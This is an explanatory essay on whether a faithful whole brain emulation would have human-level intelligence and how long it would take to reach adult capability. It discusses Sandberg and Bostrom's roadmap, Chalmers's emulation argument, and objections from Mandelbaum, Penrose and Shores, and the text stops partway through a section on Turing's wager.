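# Whether a Brain Emulation Would Be as Intelligent as a Human, and How Long It Would Take to Reach Adult Capability

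## What a brain emulation is

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the workings of a particular brain, not only its behaviour. It is also called "whole brain emulation" or, in science fiction and some philosophy, "uploading". *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes scanning one brain in fine detail, turning the scan into software, and running the software on hardware powerful enough for it to act much as the original brain would have. Nobody has done this with a human brain. *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026), an article from the Allen Institute in Seattle, puts this a few decades away.

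Whether a faithful emulation of a human brain would have human-level intelligence is a separate question from how long it would take to reach adult capability. Human-level intelligence here means the ability to learn and do the range of mental tasks that ordinary people can, and adult capability means the knowledge, skill and judgement of an ordinary adult. A perfect emulation of a newborn's brain would have the newborn's capacity to learn a language and a trade, but it could not yet speak or work, and a child needs most of two decades to get that far. A perfect emulation of a forty-year-old's brain would have the language and the trade from the start. Either emulation might also run on a computer so slow that a single thought would take years.

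### From a living brain to a running model

A brain works through neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along their fibres to other neurons. The signal passes between neurons at a synapse, a junction whose strength determines how much the spike affects the receiving neuron. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses. The connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses. Synapses strengthen, weaken, form and disappear over time, and this plasticity is how a brain learns and matures.

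A connectome that maps only the brain's wiring omits ion concentrations and receptor density, which *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) counts as part of the brain's state. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about how much the wiring alone can reveal. At a 2012 Columbia University event described in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Sebastian Seung argued that connectomes could give insight into perception and memory. J. Anthony Movshon replied that someone who knew every connection would still not understand how the brain turns electrical signals into thought and behaviour.

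For this reason, the usual plan for an emulation involves more than a map. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical review of the field, describes three steps.

Researchers begin by using electrodes or fluorescent indicators to record which neurons fire in the living brain, and when, as the animal perceives and acts. These recordings help them set values in the model that cannot be determined from the wiring, such as the strength of a given synapse. Researchers also check the finished model's activity against the recordings.

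The next step is to map the brain's structure, which destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image each section under an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes.

The last step is to build the model and run it. Each digital neuron is a set of equations that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and the connectome determines which neurons it sends signals to. The full plan also includes a robotic or virtual body. A program translates light, sound and perhaps hormones into signals for the model, and the model's activity into movement or speech. A model that senses and acts in this way is called an embodied emulation.

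Randal Koene, who co-wrote the paper on fidelity, thinks early plans neglected the problem of finding out what the parts do. In *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he objected that the Oxford work dealt almost entirely with acquiring structure and did not explicitly address how to work out the function of a component whose insides are unknown.

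### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation. A simulation matches the outputs of the system it models, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the system's internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing those causes at a chosen level of detail.

A large language model, a program that learns to predict text, can convincingly imitate a person's style and opinions after being trained on their diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, and a great many different brains could have produced the same pages. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory itself, or report that there was none.

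Sandberg and Bostrom give the distinction in symbols. Let a brain have a state *x*(*t*) that changes by a rule *f* under inputs *I*, and let *g* turn the state into outputs:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)),  *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A model has its own state *X*, rule *F* and output function *G*. If it starts in nearly the same state as the brain, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance, it simulates the brain. It emulates the brain only if *F* is the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The diary model fails this condition however good its prose is, because its rule for choosing the next word is not the rule that took the diarist's brain from one state to the next.

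Taken literally, this definition is too strict for brains. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the copy and the original grow until the two behave differently. Brains are also noisy, yet people still think coherently. Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard is that the model's errors should stay smaller than the brain's own noise. Anything the emulation does is then something the original might have done, although the two would not say exactly the same things.

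The terms remain unsettled even among specialists. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 review, calls large language models widely successful simulations of the brain, but in his essay *Building Brains on a Computer* he says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's. The guide is right under the definitions above, since a simulation can have any architecture. The guide also says that language models surpass people at many cognitive tasks. This is evidence that a machine can have ability without copying a brain, but not evidence about whether copying a brain would be enough.

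### How much detail is enough

The phrase "a chosen level of detail" does not specify which level to use, which is the hardest decision. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from abstract modules of the mind to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop, most experts placed the necessary level between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the cell's metabolic chemistry. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two others thought that the states or positions of protein complexes might matter, at least in the first emulations.

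All these answers depend on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which is that the fine details below some level don't affect what happens above it. Computers have such a level, since a program runs the same way whatever the individual electrons are doing. Sandberg and Bostrom write that if the brain doesn't have one, whole brain emulation is infeasible.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) grade models on seven biological dimensions, each running from pure simulation to full emulation. The web edition of their review, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, summarises what a model needs to count as a "minimal brain emulation".

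| Dimension | Lowest level | Highest level | Minimum for an emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial connections | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Accurate connectome at the level of synapses |
| Share of neurons | A small circuit | Roughly the whole body | Roughly all the brain's neurons |
| Cell types | One type | Many types, possibly including cells other than neurons | Some diversity |
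| Plasticity | None | Connections grow and disappear | Not on the list |
| Neuron model | Simple units without spikes | Neurons with several compartments | Point neurons |
| Neuromodulation | None | Several interacting systems with feedback | Not on the list |
| Time resolution | None, or only "before" and "after" | Microseconds or finer | The timescale of spikes |

A point neuron is a digital neuron with no shape. It adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. A compartment model divides the cell into pieces and calculates the voltage in each. In neuromodulation, chemicals such as dopamine change how neurons respond to their inputs.

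"Whole brain" also has a numerical threshold, which has changed. The September 2025 text sets it at 90 per cent of the brain's neurons, and the web edition at 95 per cent of the neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume.

The two gaps in the last column matter for intelligence. A model with fixed synapses could meet the minimum but be unable to learn anything lasting, and human-level intelligence includes the ability to learn. In his guide, Schons uses a stricter standard, which he calls "biologically faithful" emulation. It includes the growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulatory systems, compartment neurons and a virtual body. He presents it as a working definition, since no official one exists. Something close to his list looks like the better starting point for an emulation meant to think like a person, and perhaps to grow up.

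A model can meet a list of requirements and still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, which researchers measure by comparing the model's predictions with the biological brain. Fidelity here means how closely a model's activity and behaviour match those of the brain it copies, and a faithful emulation is one with high fidelity. Existing models of worm and fly brains reproduce a handful of behaviours and fall well short of that standard.

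### What a copy might preserve

A copy of a brain could keep some features of the original and lose others. Sandberg and Bostrom set a separate criterion of success for each possibility.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* describes a "species generic" emulation as one that shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn whatever people can learn, without resembling anyone in particular. An "individual" emulation also keeps most of one person's memories and skills, and its activity is more like that person's than like anyone else's. The paper's suggested test for an animal emulation is whether someone familiar with the animal can recognise it.

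Even if an emulation did everything a person does, one could still ask whether it has experiences, and whether it is the person who was scanned or a new person with the same memories. Sandberg and Bostrom consider these questions of consciousness and personal identity poorly understood and hard to test, and leave them out of their analysis.

Asking an emulation whether it is the same person as the original would not help much to settle the question. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, included the question of whether an emulation would amount to genuine revival. One respondent noted that an emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would keep expressing that enthusiasm simply because it was faithful. Some supporters of emulation hold that every running copy immediately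 becomes a distinct person, and that ending it would be a death.

The question about human-level intelligence concerns what an emulation can do, not whose memories it has or whether it is conscious. The interviewer in the MIRI conversation with Koene also focused on ability, defining whole brain emulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's criterion of "social role-fit", which an emulation meets if it can fill a human role, for instance by performing all the tasks of an ordinary job. Adult capability is close to that standard. Sandberg and Bostrom think that emulation up to this level requires no strong metaphysical assumptions, and David Chalmers's argument that a faithful emulation would be as intelligent as its original does not depend on a theory of consciousness.

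### Where an emulation starts, and how fast it runs

An emulation could begin at different points in a life.

With an adult start, engineers build the emulation from a scan of an adult brain, including its memories and skills. If the copy meets the criterion for an individual emulation, it has most of the original's adult capability. Without plasticity, though, it would form no lasting new memories and would soon be of little use in a job.

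An emulation with a newborn start begins as an infant brain and has to grow up. It could do without any adult's memories, but its plasticity would have to work correctly for a very long time. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by how long they can keep learning, from seconds through days to years, and a newborn start would require the top grade. The emulation would also need a body and surroundings to learn from, and probably people.

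The remaining possibility is to grow the brain from a modelled embryo. An early embryo has no brain to scan, so the model would have to reproduce how cells divide, turn into neurons and find the cells they connect to. The model would produce the connectome instead of starting from one. The emulated child would then still have its whole childhood ahead. This route is not part of Sandberg and Bostrom's plan, which starts with a scan of an existing brain.

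For all three, the waiting time depends on two clocks. Subjective time is time as it passes inside the emulated brain (the term does not presuppose that the emulation is conscious). Wall-clock time is time as it passes outside the computer. Dividing the first by the second gives the speed factor:

speed factor = subjective time ÷ wall-clock time

At a speed factor of 1 the emulation keeps pace with a living brain. Above 1 it runs faster, and below 1 slower.

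According to Schons's essay, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a simplified simulation with 86 billion neurons in 2024. It covered about five minutes of biological time at 1/120th of natural speed, which would have taken about ten hours of real time. At that speed, an emulation that started as a newborn would take 120 years to reach the age of one.

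## The argument that a faithful emulation would be as intelligent as its original

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses brain emulation to argue that people could create human-level artificial intelligence. His argument has four lines:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
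4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"AI" here means an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. The conclusion is therefore about what people could do if they wanted to and nothing stopped them.

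### What supports the premises

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. The heart and kidneys are machines in this sense, and he sees no reason in biology or physics to treat the brain differently. Anyone who denies that the brain is a machine would have to hold that something non-mechanical helps to drive behaviour. The most natural such view is a strong dualism, in which a non-physical mind acts on the neurons. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for this one. He also thinks that engineers might emulate even a non-physical influence, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

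He argues that we could emulate the brain because a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and simulating a machine's microphysics closely enough is a way of emulating the machine. Some philosophers and physicists deny that a computer could simulate a brain's microphysics that closely. Even if these critics are wrong, the argument shows only that emulation is possible in principle. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that tracking every molecule in a human brain would take about 10⁴³ calculations per second. On the faster of their two price trends, a million dollars would buy that much computing power in 2111, and on the slower one in 2201. Each date assumes that the price of computing keeps falling at a constant rate.

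The practical case for the premise therefore rests on coarser copies, which are expected sooner. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated progress in scanning, computing, neuroscience and funding, and found a significant chance of emulation before 2064 if it is feasible at all. One scanning method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue so that light microscopes can resolve finer detail. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning a human brain this way in one year would require about 16,000 microscopes, whose components would cost one to two billion dollars in total, and 1,000 to 2,000 full-time staff to process the tissue. The estimate doesn't include turning the scan into a working model. Schons calls human-scale emulation within our lifetime "a monumental task".

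These forecasts concern when someone might build an emulation, not how intelligent it would be. AI could also arrive without emulation. Chalmers gives a parallel argument that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to produce it too, and he lists machine learning among the possible routes. Whether an emulation would be as intelligent as its original depends almost entirely on the step from emulation to AI.

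### Why the step to intelligence looks safe

Chalmers defines an emulation as a simulation of the brain's internal processes in enough detail to replicate its approximate patterns of behaviour. He then needs only the claim that a system which replicates human behaviour is intelligent. He makes this true by stipulation, since for the purposes of the argument he measures intelligence wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, where behaviour means a system's physical outputs.

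Dispositions matter because a system can match someone's behaviour without having that person's ability. A recording of a grandmaster's chess game contains all the grandmaster's moves, but it can't respond if the opponent plays something else. An emulation has to respond in the right way to situations the original never faced. Some of these responses take years to develop. A person who has never studied nursing may be disposed to become a competent nurse after three years of training, and a copy of that person should be too. An emulated newborn would score far below the average human on any test given today, but if it had the newborn's dispositions, it would still count as having human-level intelligence.

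The stipulation sets aside John Searle and Ned Block's objection that a system could reproduce everything a brain does and still have no mind. Fabiano writes in a short encyclopedia entry, *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, that the argument's most debated assumption is perhaps that either an emulation could be conscious or human intelligence doesn't depend on consciousness. Whether or not it was conscious, an emulation that kept a company's accounts as well as a bookkeeper would have the bookkeeper's ability.

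Comparing a copy with its original also avoids the difficulty of measuring intelligence. Some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity, which makes it hard to compare people with machines of a very different design. An accurate copy of someone who is good at chess and bad with maps would have the same strengths and weaknesses, so nobody would need to combine them into one score.

The argument gives no reason to expect an emulation to be more intelligent than its original. Chalmers points out that emulation isn't an "extendible" method, one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Making an accurate copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. He also distinguishes speed from intelligence, so an emulation on a fast computer would reach the same answers sooner. Engineers might later modify the emulated brain, but they would need another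 method to work out what to change.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

If a faithful emulation is one that would behave as its original would in any situation, and intelligence is a matter of behaviour, then a faithful emulation of an intelligent person is intelligent nearly by definition. The claim is safe because it assumes the emulation is faithful, and all the difficulty lies in building one. It is not quite true by definition because Chalmers asks only for approximate patterns of behaviour, and an emulation could roughly match its original in small talk while making serious errors in algebra.

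If "faithful" instead means copying every neuron and synapse, the claim that such a model would behave like the person is empirical, not true by definition. Models of worm and fly brains already provide some tests of it. It would be a mistake to accept the conclusion for the first sense of "faithful" and then apply it to a model that is faithful only in the second.

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues against the empirical claim that copying a person's connectome would be enough to copy their psychology. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, chemicals called neuromodulators act on every neuron and synapse. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, and can activate or silence a whole circuit. Drugs can quickly put a person to sleep or cause hallucinations, probably without changing the brain's wiring. Two brains with the same connectome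 could therefore be in very different mental states.

Synapses raise a similar problem. Sandberg and Bostrom report that some are "silent", meaning they lack a receptor needed to pass on signals, and that stimulation can make them active. Silent and active synapses look the same in micrographs, so a model built from a scan that recorded only shape would have working connections where the original brain had silent ones.

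This is strong evidence that a copy of the wiring alone would not be enough. How much it weakens the case for emulation in general depends on how much detail below the level of wiring a model must include. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap provides a useful scale of these levels. The computing requirements are their 2008 estimates for emulating a human brain at natural speed.

| Level | What the model represents | Calculations per second |
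|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing at a high level, as in classic AI | No estimate |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Brain regions and the links between them | No estimate |
| 3. Analogue network population | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking neural network | The firing of single neurons, and changing synapses | 10¹⁸ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, currents, voltages and states of modulation | 10²² |
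| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins, and gene expression | 10²⁶ |
| 8. States of protein complexes | Also how proteins fit together | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10³⁰ |
| 10. Single molecules | Also the position and random behaviour of each molecule | 10⁴³ |
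| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate |

Mandelbaum argues that anyone who accepts his evidence must either hold that consciousness depends on our particular biology or place the functions that make up the mind below the level of the neuron, "perhaps far below". On the second view, emulation loses its appeal as a shortcut. He considers emulation unfeasible if the model would have to duplicate the brain molecule for molecule.

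But the table has several levels between a wiring diagram and single molecules. Neuromodulators first appear at the electrophysiology level, and a model that tracks their concentrations needs about a billion-billionth of the computing power of one that tracks every molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom think it very likely that an emulation will need neuromodulators that scientists haven't yet discovered. They rate the implementation problems as minor in their summary table, but in the text they call quantitative models of these interactions "a sizeable challenge". Koene thinks it's probably unnecessary to map every protein throughout the brain. He told MIRI that researchers would instead study the molecules thoroughly in representative pieces of tissue, and learn from those how to set the model's parameters from what they can measure elsewhere. That seems reasonable, but it depends on the pieces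 being representative.

Mandelbaum also argues that an emulation might lack motivation. If consciousness needs biology, and wanting something partly consists in feeling a certain way, then an emulation may have no desires. It would then have no reason to think or do anything, however much it knew. But the original's desires affected its behaviour, so an emulation that sat idle would have failed to copy that behaviour and wouldn't be faithful in the first sense. If it did work as the original did, then whatever it lacked would not be an ability. The argument does show that a builder can't copy only someone's reasoning and leave out the chemistry of mood and drive.

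In a later chapter that Mandelbaum quotes, Sandberg defined the goal as "full functional equivalence", meaning that a model replicates all the relevant behavioural properties and the internal causal links. This definition covers both senses of "faithful", but the word "relevant" leaves open which details matter. Sandberg also wrote that the philosophy of mind seemed to contain no convincing knock-down argument against emulation. Mandelbaum agrees that there isn't one but still recommends serious scepticism.

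Experiments could narrow the disagreement. Sandberg and Bostrom propose building a "gold standard" model of a small piece of brain at the highest possible resolution and then removing detail until its behaviour noticeably changes. Any detail that makes no difference can be left out of larger models. Shores (2011) likewise thinks philosophers could use the success or failure of emulation as evidence in debates about the mind.

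### Finite precision and noise

The quantities in a brain vary more or less continuously, while a digital computer rounds every number it stores. Sandberg and Bostrom answer the worry about rounding with a calculation. If a computer stores a signal in *M* bits, the ratio of the signal to the rounding error is roughly

20 log₁₀(2^*M*) ≈ 6*M* decibels

Each extra bit used to store a value halves the rounding error. A signal that ranges over 100 millivolts, stored in 16 bits, moves in steps of about 1.5 microvolts. Electrical recordings from brain tissue have a background noise of tens of microvolts, so the rounding error would be much smaller than the noise. The same reasoning applies to chemical concentrations, and where 16 bits are too few, a programmer can use 32.

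Sandberg and Bostrom also cite noise to justify their looser standard, under which a model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own fluctuations. Synapses are unreliable, and some processes inside them depend on so few molecules that chance affects the outcome. A brain that needed every synapse to have exactly the right strength at every moment would not work for long. Where the noise itself is useful, as when it helps a sense organ detect a faint signal, a programmer can add random numbers to the model.

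People have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity stopped. Sandberg and Bostrom take this as evidence that the pattern of neural firing at a given moment isn't essential to a person's abilities, and that an emulation could start up from the brain's structure and chemistry. It would probably lose its memory of the time just before the scan.

Shores argues that the roadmap gives too little importance to noise and analogue computation. A more basic limitation is that brains tolerate the disturbances they normally meet, and a modelling error may be of a different kind. Suppose that each synapse in a model is 5 per cent too strong or too weak at random. Many of these errors would cancel out when a neuron adds up thousands of inputs. If instead every inhibitory synapse is 5 per cent too weak, the errors don't cancel, and the whole network becomes more excitable.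 Leaving out a neuromodulator causes a similar systematic error in every cell that responds to it. Small random disturbances can matter too. Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decision by stimulating a single neuron. Noise tolerance is a good reason to think that perfect copying is unnecessary, but it doesn't establish how large an error is safe.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

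Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes two ways a person might become non-biological. One is to scan the brain and load the result into a computer, and the other is to replace parts of the brain gradually. The gradual route provides a thought experiment in favour of emulation.

If a surgeon replaced one of your neurons with a device that received the same signals and always sent the same signals on, with the same timing, the neighbouring neurons would receive exactly what they would have received anyway. They would therefore do what they would have done anyway, and so would the neurons beyond them and finally the muscles, so you would go on talking and behaving as before. The same reasoning applies to replacing a second neuron, and each one after that, until all of your roughly 86 billion neurons are gone. If the devices are small computers, one large computer running all their programs,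 with the same connections between them, should produce the same behaviour too.

The reasoning is valid, but it depends heavily on the word "exactly". It isn't enough for each replacement to make no noticeable difference, because differences too small to notice can add up. Nobody would notice if the surgeon removed a single neuron and put nothing in its place, yet a patient who lost all of them would die. Similarly, if the devices copied electrical signals perfectly but ignored dopamine, the first thousand replacements might do no visible harm, but by the end dopamine would have no effect on the patient's brain.

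So each device has to reproduce every way a neuron influences the rest of the brain. Besides sending spikes, a neuron releases chemicals that spread beyond its synapses, changes the strength of its connections, and grows new ones. The thought experiment shows that if engineers can build a full substitute for one neuron of each kind, and fit each substitute to the cell it replaces, the size of the brain adds no new obstacle in principle, but it can't show that such a substitute exists.

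There is some evidence that a substitute needn't imitate all of a neuron's internal physics. Sandberg and Bostrom cite Eugene Izhikevich's comparison of simplified neuron models with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates the currents through the cell's membrane. Izhikevich's own two-variable model reproduces 21 features of how real neurons fire, compared with 19 for Hodgkin–Huxley, and needs 13 calculations per simulated millisecond instead of 1,200. But his comparison covers only the current in the cell body, leaving out synapses and dendrites. Dendrites are the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs, and they do some processing of their own.

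### Which success criterion intelligence requires

Sandberg and Bostrom arrange their criteria of success in a hierarchy. The lowest levels are an inventory of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines them, none of which counts as an emulation. Next comes a "functional" emulation, which produces basic brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep or the patterns of a waking state. Above it are the species generic emulation, which behaves and learns as people in general do, and the individual emulation of one particular person. The highest levels are the criteria of social role, consciousness and personal identity.

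To have human-level intelligence, an emulation must meet the species generic criterion. A functional emulation isn't enough, since a network can have the rhythms of a waking brain and still be unable to learn to count. An individual emulation is more than is needed, since a copy that had lost the memory of its original's first day at school could learn just as quickly as the original.

The lower target would relax some demands on the scan. A model with the right kinds of neurons and the right learning rules, but some errors in the strengths of its synapses, might lose particular memories and still be able to form new ones. But language and reasoning also depend on synaptic strengths set by learning, and nobody knows how many errors an emulation of an adult brain could contain before it lost those general abilities too.

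An emulation of a generic human mind would still need to model chemistry, because every human brain depends on it. John Fiala, who introduced the scale of levels at the 2007 workshop, thought that spiking networks were the minimum for capturing what is specific to one brain. He thought a model would probably need the metabolome level or finer to capture fully what ion channels, chemical messengers and chance events at synapses contribute to the brain's computing.

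Filling a social role is near the top of the hierarchy of criteria, but Sandberg and Bostrom say its relation to the lower criteria isn't obvious. A species-generic emulation could in principle meet it by growing up and learning a job. A project that tried to copy a particular person but failed to preserve their memories might still produce a human-level intelligence, though it would have to relearn that person's trade.

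## Objections from computability, understanding and the body

In his argument from emulation to AI, Chalmers assumes that a computer can reproduce whatever in the brain produces intelligent behaviour. Some critics deny this, and others think that finding out what to reproduce would take too long. A third group accepts that an emulation might behave just like a person, but denies that it would understand or feel anything. A lack of consciousness counts against an emulation's intelligence only if it changes what the emulation can do.

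### Gödel's theorem and Penrose

The physicist Roger Penrose argues that no computer program could reproduce human mathematical insight. He starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. For any consistent formal system F that contains enough arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence, G(F), that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F could prove it, F would have proved a falsehood. So F can't prove it, which makes the sentence true.

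In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas concluded from this that minds aren't machines. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, Lucas held that any machine that produces theorems corresponds to some formal system and so can never produce that system's Gödel sentence, whereas a person can see that the sentence is true. Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence of its own.

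But a person can be sure that G(F) is true only if they are sure that F is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that F can prove "if F is consistent, then G(F) is true" but can't prove that F is consistent. People would be in the same position if a program captured their reasoning and they couldn't tell whether that program was consistent. Penrose thinks they could tell, by checking its axioms and rules. Chalmers replies that a simulation of a whole brain would be a huge computation that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no", rather than a neat list of axioms and rules, and that nobody could certify its consistency by inspection.

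Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains a second argument, which doesn't require anyone to inspect F. In Chalmers's simplified version it goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that F captures my powers of reasoning, or in short that I am F.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F".
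3. I therefore know that G(F′) is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove G(F′).
5. But I am F, reasoning with the added statement "I am F", so I can prove only what F′ can.
6. This is a contradiction, so F doesn't capture my reasoning, and neither does any other formal system.

Chalmers takes this argument more seriously than the first, but thinks the mistake lies in step 2. He argues that any reasoner who is certain of its own consistency will contradict itself, whether or not it is a computer. Write B(A) for "the reasoner believes A", and construct a sentence G for which the reasoner can prove

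G ↔ not B(G)

If the reasoner believed G, it would believe that it believed G. Because of the equivalence, it would also believe that it didn't, so its beliefs would be inconsistent. A reasoner that is certain of its own consistency therefore concludes that it doesn't believe G. But this conclusion is equivalent to G, so the reasoner now accepts G and ends up with the contradiction it had ruled out. The derivation doesn't depend on the reasoner being a program, so Penrose can't attribute the contradiction to the supposition that we are F.

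Penrose (1996) replied that the problem disappears if the reasoner only claims that particular computations never stop. G is not a claim of that kind, so the reasoner never has to assert it. This answers the charge that trusting oneself is always contradictory, but it doesn't establish that human mathematicians are sound or can know that they are. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. Penrose says that mathematicians can correct such errors and that only the truths they regard as unassailable matter, but the computer scientist Drew McDermott finds the notion of unassailable truth too vague to support the argument. A mathematician who is shown a program and told "this is you" could conclude that it isn't, that their own reasoning has a hidden flaw, or that their reasoning is sound but they can't be certain of it. If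 a faithful emulation of Penrose were possible, it would go through the same six steps and wrongly deny that it was its own program.

The logician Wrigley, in *Gödel and the nature of the mind*, also thinks it is a mistake to infer from Gödel's theorems that a computer couldn't implement a mind. Turing (1950) had already given a simpler reply to such arguments, which was that each machine has questions it can't answer correctly, but nobody had proved that people have no such limits.

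Penrose thinks a computer couldn't properly simulate the brain's physical action, so a digital emulation would at some point behave differently from its original. He therefore rejects the view that a computer could simulate everything the brain does physically and lack only awareness. If he is right, nobody can build a faithful emulation on an ordinary computer.

Gödel's theorem doesn't show where an emulation's behaviour would differ from a person's. Penrose's argument is about an idealised mathematician, whereas a real person can take in only a finite amount of information in a lifetime, to a finite precision. A large enough table could therefore list a suitable response to everything that might happen to them. Nobody could build that table, but a program that matches one person's dispositions for life is logically possible.

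Penrose needs a physical theory as well as a logical argument to explain what an emulation would get wrong. He proposes that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Stanley Klein's objections that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for such effects to be easy to find, and that Penrose concedes that neurons fire in a classical, non-quantum way.

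### Analogue signals and noise

Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, agrees that something other than a brain could have a mind, but doubts that a purely digital emulation would be adequate. Spikes are all-or-nothing, like digital signals, but the intervals between them vary continuously, as do synapse strengths and firing thresholds. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that rounding errors would be smaller than the brain's own noise. In what he calls an "argument for noise", Shores replies that the noise is part of what makes the brain work.

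He cites A. F. Murray's 1991 finding that analogue noise helped artificial neural networks adapt more than digital noise did. A slightly wrong connection can lead the network to a better setting. He also cites Alexandre Pouget's work on neurons that respond differently to the same stimulus each time. This variation may help people judge how uncertain they are, for instance when their brakes fail near a busy junction. Others have linked creativity to random variation.

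Programmers can supply an emulation with noise by adding random numbers to the model, in steps too small to make any difference to a synapse. Without useful noise, the emulation might learn badly, which would make it less intelligent. Philip Johnson-Laird, whose work on creativity Shores cites, suggested giving computers artificial random variation to make them more creative, and Turing recommended a random element in learning machines. More generally, *Toward a formal theory for computing machines made out of whatever physics offers* states that a Turing machine, an idealised digital computer, can simulate any physical system whose defining equations are known. Some theorists think an analogue machine could compute things no digital computer can, but that would require infinitely precise values, which noise prevents any physical machine from having.

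Shores then argues that the brain's noise may be too wild to copy. It resembles "pink" or 1/f noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Following the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, he associates such noise with extreme events that are far more common than a bell curve predicts and have lasting effects. But 1/f noise doesn't have to contain extreme events, since the term describes how fluctuations are spread over time. Programmers can also generate random numbers with frequent extremes or long-lasting effects. Measuring the brain's noise would be harder, because an hour's recording reveals little about events that happen once a decade.

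Shores also questions Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption that a builder needs only low-level data and the local rules by which the brain's state changes. The neurologist Todd Feinberg argues that all the brain's levels work together, with none above the others. Shores thinks that if Feinberg is right, builders would have to understand the higher levels before they could program the lower ones. But this doesn't follow if each neuron responds only to the signals, chemicals and electric fields that reach it. A program that gets those local responses right will also reproduce the cooperation between neurons, just as a weather model can produce a storm without containing a rule for storms.

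Shores's final argument is that an emulation would diverge from its original. He compares emulating a person to copying a slot machine. If the copy gave the same result as the original on every pull, one could use it to predict the original, which is supposed to be unpredictable. A copy with its own random results might be more faithful. An emulated person would likewise have their own random fluctuations, and Shores thinks they might become an entirely different person.

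This would matter a great deal to someone who hoped to survive as an emulation, but it needn't make the emulation any less intelligent. Turing's reply to the objection that the nervous system is continuous gives a good example. A differential analyser is an analogue calculating machine whose answers vary slightly. A digital computer can't predict exactly what answer the analyser will give for π, but it can choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. An examiner would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. In the same way, an emulation's answers could differ from its original's and be just as sensible.

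Some divergences from the original person would be harmless, such as taking a different route to work, but others would be losses of ability, such as no longer being able to find the office. A post in The New Atlantis warns that tiny errors in a brain model's basic units could add up to wild differences in behaviour, as they can when a processor malfunctions at a small but regular rate. Philosophical argument can't settle which kind of divergence a given modelling error would cause, so researchers would have to run the model and test it.

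### Turing's wager

Even if the brain follows computable rules, somebody has to discover them. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that used 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number, and suggested that even a thousand years wouldn't be enough. At two seconds per question, a thousand years would cover about one in every 630,000 possible numbers.

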